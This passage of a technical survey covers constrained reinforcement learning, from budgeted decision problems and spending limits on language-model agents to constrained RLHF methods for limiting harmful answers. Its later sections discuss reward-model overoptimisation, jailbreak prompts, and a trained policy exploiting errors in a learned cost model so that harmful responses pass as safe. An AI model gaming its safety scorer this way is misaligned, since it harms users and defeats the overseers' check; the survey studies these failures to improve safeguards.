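*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a similar result for a producer that maximises profit under a carbon limit of 31.35. The exact solution randomises between dirty and clean energy in one state, and the price of emissions is 1.20. A learning algorithm with an adjustable price found a deterministic approximation, and its price settled at 1.40. Its emissions averaged 28.4, compared with 99.1 for an algorithm that ignored the limit, and its profit was 178.4 rather than 257.8.

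### Sharing a budget across many problems

In an ordinary CMDP, the designer fixes the limit before solving the problem. In a budgeted MDP, the policy takes the budget b as an input, and the solution is a function V(s, b), the best expected return from state s when expected resource use is at most b.

This is useful when many problems share a budget but do not otherwise affect one another, as when a company can offer discounts to 200 customers. If each customer can be in one of ten states, there are 10^200 joint states, far too many to plan over. But the company can work out V for each customer separately and then choose budgets b_i to

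maximise Σ_i V_i(s_i, b_i), subject to Σ_i b_i ≤ B.

Suppose 100 of the customers are new and 100 are regulars. The first unit of spending on a new customer returns 5 and the second returns 2. For a regular, the figures are 3 and 1. With a budget of 250, the company should spend one unit on every customer and the remaining 50 on second units for half the new customers. This returns 900, compared with 875 if it spends 1.25 on each customer. The return on the last unit, 2, is the price of the budget. A manager who knows this price can decide how much to spend on one customer without looking at the others.

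If the spending on each customer depends on chance, the company meets its budget only on average. With many independent customers, the gap between its spending and the budget is small, and the company can reduce it further by recalculating the allocation from the money it has left.

In the knapsack variant, named after the puzzle of packing a bag of limited capacity, the episode ends when the budget runs out. Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 units. A project uses 4 units and returns 5, while an errand uses 1 and returns 1. Under an average limit of 10, the agent can complete two projects in half of its runs and three in the others, for an average return of 12.5. But three projects use 12 units, so under a hard limit the best it can do is two projects and two errands, for a return of 12. With 1,002 units, the two returns would be 1,252.5 and 1,252. The average limit is therefore a good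 approximation when each action uses only a small part of the budget. If the amount an action uses is uncertain, the agent also has to weigh the risk that the action will use too much, ending the run and forfeiting later rewards.

### Average budgets for language-model agents

Language models can often do better by writing more, calling more tools or consulting a more expensive model, but all of these cost money. The simplest way to control this spending is to penalise it at a fixed rate. *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (2026) describes a version in which a router's reward is its success minus λ for each unit of compute. Varying λ produces the possible trade-offs between success and compute, but the designer has to train the router to find out how much compute it will use at a given λ.

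In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead limited the average number of tokens and let the penalty per token adjust. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens and tested it on four benchmarks.

| Model | Correct answers | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| Fixed length penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 |
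| Adjustable price | 50.3% | 2,462 |

The adjustable penalty did better on both measures, although a different fixed penalty might have narrowed the gap. Because the limit was on the average, the model could still write more when a problem was hard. It used 3,976 tokens per answer on problems from AIME, a difficult competition, and 1,556 on the easier MATH benchmark. The overall average exceeded 2,000 tokens, but the limit on the average applied only to the training problems, where answers could be at most 4,000 tokens long, compared with 32,000 in the tests.

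Penalising every token made the model collapse early in training into extremely short, useless answers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues therefore penalise only the tokens in each answer that exceed the limit, while still adjusting the penalty per token according to the average length. This can penalise a long answer that a limit on the average would allow. They prove that the resulting loss of accuracy is at most the limit divided by the maximum length. With a limit of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, that bound is 50 percentage points, so the experiments are much better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

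In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to handle complaints about food deliveries while giving vouchers in no more than 30% of conversations. Another language model played the customers and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

| Price of a voucher | Conversations with vouchers | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed | 24.6% | 2.52 |
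| Adjusted by the PID rule | 30.8% | 2.74 |

The fixed penalty made the agent give too few vouchers, while the PID rule brought it close to the limit. Satisfaction was higher than with no penalty, but the constraint itself cannot explain this, since removing a limit never lowers the best achievable result. The difference must come from noise, imperfect training or the agent's other rewards. The voucher rate also depended on who was complaining, and with an easier mix of customers the same agent gave vouchers in 34.6% of conversations.

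Rajput and Vogelstein's coding agent wrote programs from instructions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. Before training, it asked an average of 0.86 questions per task, and its code passed 69% of the tests. They trained it twice with a limit of 0.75 questions per task on average. The two trained versions asked 0.72 and 0.78 questions, and their code passed about 75% and 76% of the tests. A limit of 0.5 roughly halved the number of questions without a reliable change in accuracy, while limits of 0.25 and 0 made the agent worse than it was before training. Raising the limit above 1 brought no further gain.

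Better use of questions explains only part of the improvement, because agents whose limits were too loose to constrain them also wrote better code after training. Rajput and Vogelstein argue that using a constraint removes the need to tune a penalty for each budget, but they trained a separate agent for each of their seven limits and did not test a fixed penalty.

Developers can also apply limits without retraining the agent. *CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task. The rewriter's input includes examples of failures and the current penalty weight for each limit, such as a limit on excess tool use. In tests of two agents in three domains, a version of CAPO met every limit in all six combinations. Each method that used fixed weights did so in at most one. The same was true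 of each method that looked for prompts that no other prompt beat on every measure, and such prompts can still exceed every limit.

### Minimising cost at a required reliability

A company may care more about reliable answers than about spending a particular sum. In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) therefore minimise cost subject to a reliability constraint. Their agent combines a small model, LLaMA-2-7B, which they count as free, with GPT-4o, which is billed by use. In each of up to four rounds, the small model generates an answer, and GPT-4o evaluates it and generates its own. A policy then accepts one of the two answers or starts another round.

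The policy may return a set of answers. For 90% of questions, the set must include the correct answer, unless neither model would have found it in four rounds. This requirement fits the general form exactly, as does a limit on the probability of failure.

The researchers adapt CPO, the trust-region algorithm described earlier, and add conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to decide how large a set of answers has to be. The policy follows every action whose probability is above a cut-off. They adjust the cut-off during training and check it on separate questions afterwards. These are the results for 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several sources:

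| Method | Total cost (cents) | Reliability | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4.7 | 83.2% | 1.00 |
| CPO, cut-off added after training | 7.8 | 90.5% | 2.19 |
| Cut-off learned with the policy | 6.6 | 90.2% | 2.35 |

Plain CPO cost the least but missed the target. Learning the cut-off together with the policy saved about 16% compared with adding it afterwards. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it reduced the cost from 22.3 cents to 7.9 cents. These figures exclude the user's work of choosing between two or more answers. Si and colleagues did not compare their method with a fixed penalty on cost, so the savings show the benefit of learning the cut-off early but don't show whether using a constraint helps.

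### Budgets that apply to every run

A user who gives an agent ten steps for a task usually means at most ten, not ten on average. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) implements this limit by giving no reward to a run that exceeds its budget, however good the answer. Lamb and colleagues compared this rule with other rewards in a coding environment and a simple grid world. They told their agents the total and remaining budget at every turn, and trained each agent on a range of budgets so that users could choose the budget later.

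One method limits the probability of overspending separately for each budget size. With a single limit across all sizes, an agent could overspend whenever the budget was tight and make up for it by overspending less often when the budget was generous. The method learns a penalty for overspending at each size and adds a second penalty, which is not learned, that grows with the excess. In the table, the gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between a method's rate of success within budget and that of the best method at the same budget.

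| Training reward | Gap |
|---|---|
| Learned price plus a penalty for the size of the excess | 2.9 |
| No reward for a run over budget | 3.3 |
| Fixed charge for every unit used | 3.8 |
| −1 for any run over budget | 6.0 |
| Learned price alone | 7.5 |
| Run ends at the limit | 7.6 |

A learned penalty did worse than a fixed one until the researchers added a further penalty for the size of the excess. The top three methods are too close to rank with confidence, because most comparisons used only one training run. The penalty of −1 generally produced the fewest runs that exceeded the budget, but it probably made agents too cautious near the limit.

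No method kept every run within budget, so a strict limit still needs an external cut-off. Enforcing that cut-off during training worked poorly, perhaps because the agents never experienced the consequences of exceeding the budget. If longer training runs are feasible, developers should let agents exceed the budget during training, withhold the reward when they do, and enforce the cut-off only after deployment.

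## Limits on harm in language-model training

Harm in a language model's answers has no natural unit, unlike length, which a developer can count in tokens. People therefore have to label examples of harmful answers, and a second model learns to predict their labels. Developers then train the language model under a limit on its expected score from the second model.

### Prompts, responses and learned scores

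The state is the user's prompt x, and the action is the model's whole response y. A run lasts only one step, so the return is the score of that response and discounting plays no role. The starting distribution is the mix of prompts in training. The problem is then:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d,

where R scores helpfulness, C scores harm, and the averages cover both prompts and responses.

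Developers usually learn such scores through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model, which is a language model that outputs a single number, learns to predict their choices by the rule

Pr(y beats y′) = σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A response that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then raises the average reward of the language model's responses, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this training.

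### Safe RLHF

A single reward model has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two. Crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as financial crime and privacy violations, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

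A cost limit needs a zero point, which rankings can't supply. Adding 100 to every score leaves the differences between scores, and therefore the predicted choices, unchanged. Dai and colleagues therefore trained the cost model on the safety labels as well as the rankings. The extra training term favours a large σ(s·C), where s is 1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. This pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. It is like comparing each response with an imaginary one exactly on the border between safe and harmful. In the first round, the sign of C matched the crowdworkers' label for 95.6% of test responses.

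Dai and colleagues originally wanted C ≤ 0 for every response. Because this is hard to guarantee, they limited the average instead, with d = 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The price follows the rule

λ ← λ · exp(αλ(J_C − d)),

where J_C is a moving average of recent costs. This is the usual price update applied to the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive. At λ = 1 and α = 0.01, an average cost 5 points over the limit raises the price by about 5% per update.

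The starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful responses to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts. After three rounds of training, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of responses harmful. In human comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, which corresponds to being preferred about 89% and 80% of the time.

The later rounds also added fresh labels and prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, so the constraint was not the only cause of this improvement. A comparison of the adjustable weight on harm with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, gives better evidence of the constraint's effect. With GPT-4 as the judge, fixed weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but still did worse than the adjustable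 weight. In theory, a fixed weight could match it, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model leaves a single best policy at each weight. The adjustable weight may have worked better during training, or the best fixed weight may lie between those tested.

The formulation is still in use. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same Lagrange multiplier update to models that process images and text, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its algorithm on Dai and colleagues' objective, using the cost model they released.

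### Training without a moving price

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep reinforcement learning but fix the price, and charge only for the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit:

maximise J_0 − λ max(0, J_C − d).

In the two-speed example, any λ above 1 makes p = 0.3 the only best policy, which an ordinary penalty cannot do. Going faster adds more penalty than return, and going slower reduces the return without earning credit for keeping the cost below its limit.

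The excess at the optimum is at most the range of possible rewards divided by λ, since otherwise a feasible policy would score higher. Pandit and colleagues' theorem uses the largest absolute reward instead of the range, which can make the bound too small by a factor of two when rewards may be negative. In practice, they choose a moderate λ by trial, so the developer still has to tune a weight.

Other methods avoid reinforcement learning altogether. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the ranked pairs themselves, by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, add safety labels to this approach. They subtract a penalty K from the reward of every harmful response, which makes the best policy

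π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp((R(x, y) − K·1[harmful])/β),

where β is the price of moving away from the reference model π_ref. At β = 0.1 and K = 1, the harm label alone divides a response's odds by about 22,000.

A very large K makes training numerically unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues get most of its effect by editing the data. They reverse the preference in any pair where people preferred a harmful response to a safe one, and drop any pair where both responses are harmful. A moderate K then widens the gap between safe and harmful responses in the remaining pairs. An earlier method, SafeDPO, is a special case of this approach.

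This approach needs no cost model or limit because it aims to ban harm entirely, which a large enough penalty in a single reward can do. But it treats mild and severe harm alike. Dropping pairs also means the model learns nothing from prompts where every sampled response was harmful, which may be where it most needs correction. In tests on models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, Nguyen and colleagues report a consistently better balance of safety and helpfulness than with earlier methods.

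Some methods keep an explicit penalty on harm but reduce the computation needed to set its size. C-DPO, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes, adjusts the penalty within DPO. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does not change the language model's weights and applies the trade-off between reward and harm while the model generates text.

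### Holding a reward at its useful level

Constraints can also protect the helpfulness score from over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained policies on a learned reward while a "gold-standard" reward model stood in for human judgement. Past a point, raising the learned reward lowered the gold-standard score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger reward models and more data reduce this effect. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a penalty for moving away from the reference model is not enough to prevent it.

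*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) turns the reward into a constraint. The policy stays as close as possible to the reference model while bringing each component of the reward to its "proxy point", the level beyond which higher scores go with worse quality. One version requires each component to reach at least that level. Another requires it to equal that level, so the Lagrange multiplier can become negative and penalise the policy for overshooting.

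The researchers tested this with GPT-2, a small early language model, on everyday conversations. One component of the reward measured how closely the wording of a reply matched a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other text-quality measures in place of human ratings. When they maximised either component alone, this average rose and then fell.

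Both constrained versions beat ordinary RLHF, whose fixed weights were the best found in ten runs. The version with equality constraints did slightly better than the other, and it was more stable than ordinary RLHF when training lasted three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% higher or lower made the results worse. Because the two components were correlated, choosing the thresholds jointly worked better than choosing them one at a time.

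The developer still needs some access to the true objective to find the proxy points. A search that adjusted the thresholds during a single run avoided much of the computation but relied on repeated evaluations. The test covered only two components and used no human ratings. The thresholds apply only to average scores.

### When safe answers offset harmful ones

Averaging is a more serious problem for harm. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses with costs of −10 and 5. Their average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second response is harmful.

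A limit on average harm can also lead the policy to concentrate harm on dangerous requests. Suppose the Lagrange multiplier on harm is 0.1 and a request has two possible answers, a refusal with a harm score of −10 and a harmful answer with a harm score of 5. Ignoring the reference model, training favours the harmful answer if it scores more than 1.5 points higher on helpfulness. This is most likely for requests where a refusal is least helpful, and the low harm scores of harmless conversations keep the average within the limit.

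Peng and colleagues found that a limit on average cost can leave many harmful responses in place, because safe responses offset them. Their starting model was within the limit, although the cost model classified nearly half of its responses as harmful. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. When they instead penalised max(0, C), which prevents this offsetting, the number of harmful responses fell.

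This penalty works like the earlier one on excess cost, but the policy needs no memory because a run has only one step. A language model can make the average excess small but not quite zero, because it gives almost every possible response some probability. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies a related idea to supervised training by giving each training example its own penalty weight.

A designer could instead limit the share of responses that are harmful, just as designers of control tasks can limit the probability of failure. However, if the limit is 1% and requests for help with weapons make up less than 1% of prompts, a model could help with all of them and still meet the limit. The designer could prevent this by setting a separate limit for each category of harm and calculating the harmful share over only the prompts in that category.

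Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address the separate risk that a model's measured average cost falls within the limit by chance. During training, they add a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost before comparing it with the limit. They test the finished model on held-out prompts and release it only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit. With 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and 90% confidence, the measured average would have to be at least about 0.1 below the limit for the model to pass.

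In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, every released model was safe by this measure, so the failure rate is below about 9.5% at 95% confidence. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials do not show how well the test detects unsafe models. With GPT-4 as the judge, the method's responses were more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 of 100 prompts and less helpful on 30. They were more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29.

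Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings alone, so a score of zero need not mark the border between safe and harmful responses. Their guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in training. An attacker can violate this assumption by repeatedly using one prompt that elicits harmful responses.

Pandit and colleagues tested 120 such "jailbreak" prompts. Their own cost model scored 98 of the Safe RLHF model's responses as harmful, and 14 of their model's. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their model won about 59% of the time on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, counting each tie as half a win. Their method still limits only the average cost, so much of the improvement probably came from training the cost model on jailbreak examples.

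| Method | Limit on harm | How training enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Average learned cost | Adjustable price |
| Pandit and colleagues | Average learned cost | Fixed charge for any excess |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Every response, by human label | Edited pairs and a fixed penalty |
| Peng and colleagues | Every response, by learned cost | Adjustable price on each response's excess |
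| Chittepu and colleagues | Average learned cost, with a chosen confidence | Adjustable price and a held-out test |

### Exploiting the cost model

A limit on learned cost controls harm only as well as the cost model detects it. If the cost model misses some harmful responses, reinforcement learning tends to make them more likely, because on a dangerous request they score higher on helpfulness than a refusal and the cost model rates them as harmless.

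Pandit and colleagues estimated how many of the responses that a cost model passes as safe are in fact harmful. They generated responses to 1,000 prompts with their own model and with Safe RLHF's, scored both sets with both cost models, and had experts check the responses that passed. In each of the four combinations, between 6% and 9% of the passed responses were harmful. If 6% of passed responses are harmful, tightening the limit on flagged responses from 1% to 0.1% lowers the true rate of harmful responses only from about 6.9% to about 6.1%, even if every flagged response is harmful.

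The cost model can also flag safe responses as harmful. Safe RLHF's cost model rated only 94 of the 1,000 responses from its own policy as safe, although the experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. In one example, it flagged advice to call a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues blame sensitivity to keywords, which would teach a policy to avoid certain words instead of avoiding harm. However, such a high false-alarm rate is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of about 86% that Dai and colleagues measured on their own data, so differences in the prompts or the scoring may partly explain it.

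Pandit and colleagues also argue that rankings overwhelm the safety labels, because k responses produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. This argument does not apply to the training loss that Dai and colleagues describe, which counts both responses' labels in every comparison. Replacing rankings with a plain safety classifier is not clearly better. Pandit and colleagues did well with one, but Dai and colleagues found that using a classifier's output as the cost reduced harm much less.

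These tests show errors in cost models, but they do not show that a policy learned to exploit them. The evidence for exploitation comes mainly from learned rewards, as in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A constraint may be exploited less because the weight on cost falls once the average cost is within the limit, which reduces the policy's incentive to lower its cost score further. A fixed weight leaves that incentive unchanged. But under a constraint the policy still has an incentive to find helpful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless.

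Fresh human labels are a more dependable safeguard. Dai and colleagues collected new responses and retrained the cost model in every round. Its accuracy on safety labels fell from 95.6% in the first round to 84.5% in the second, perhaps because the trained policy's responses were harder to judge, although the prompts had also changed. The final figure of 2.45% harmful responses is persuasive because people, not the cost model, judged the responses. Chittepu and colleagues' safety test lacks this protection because it uses the same cost model as training and would pass a policy that had learned to exploit that model's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking a trained model with held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts, which can reveal harm that the cost model misses.
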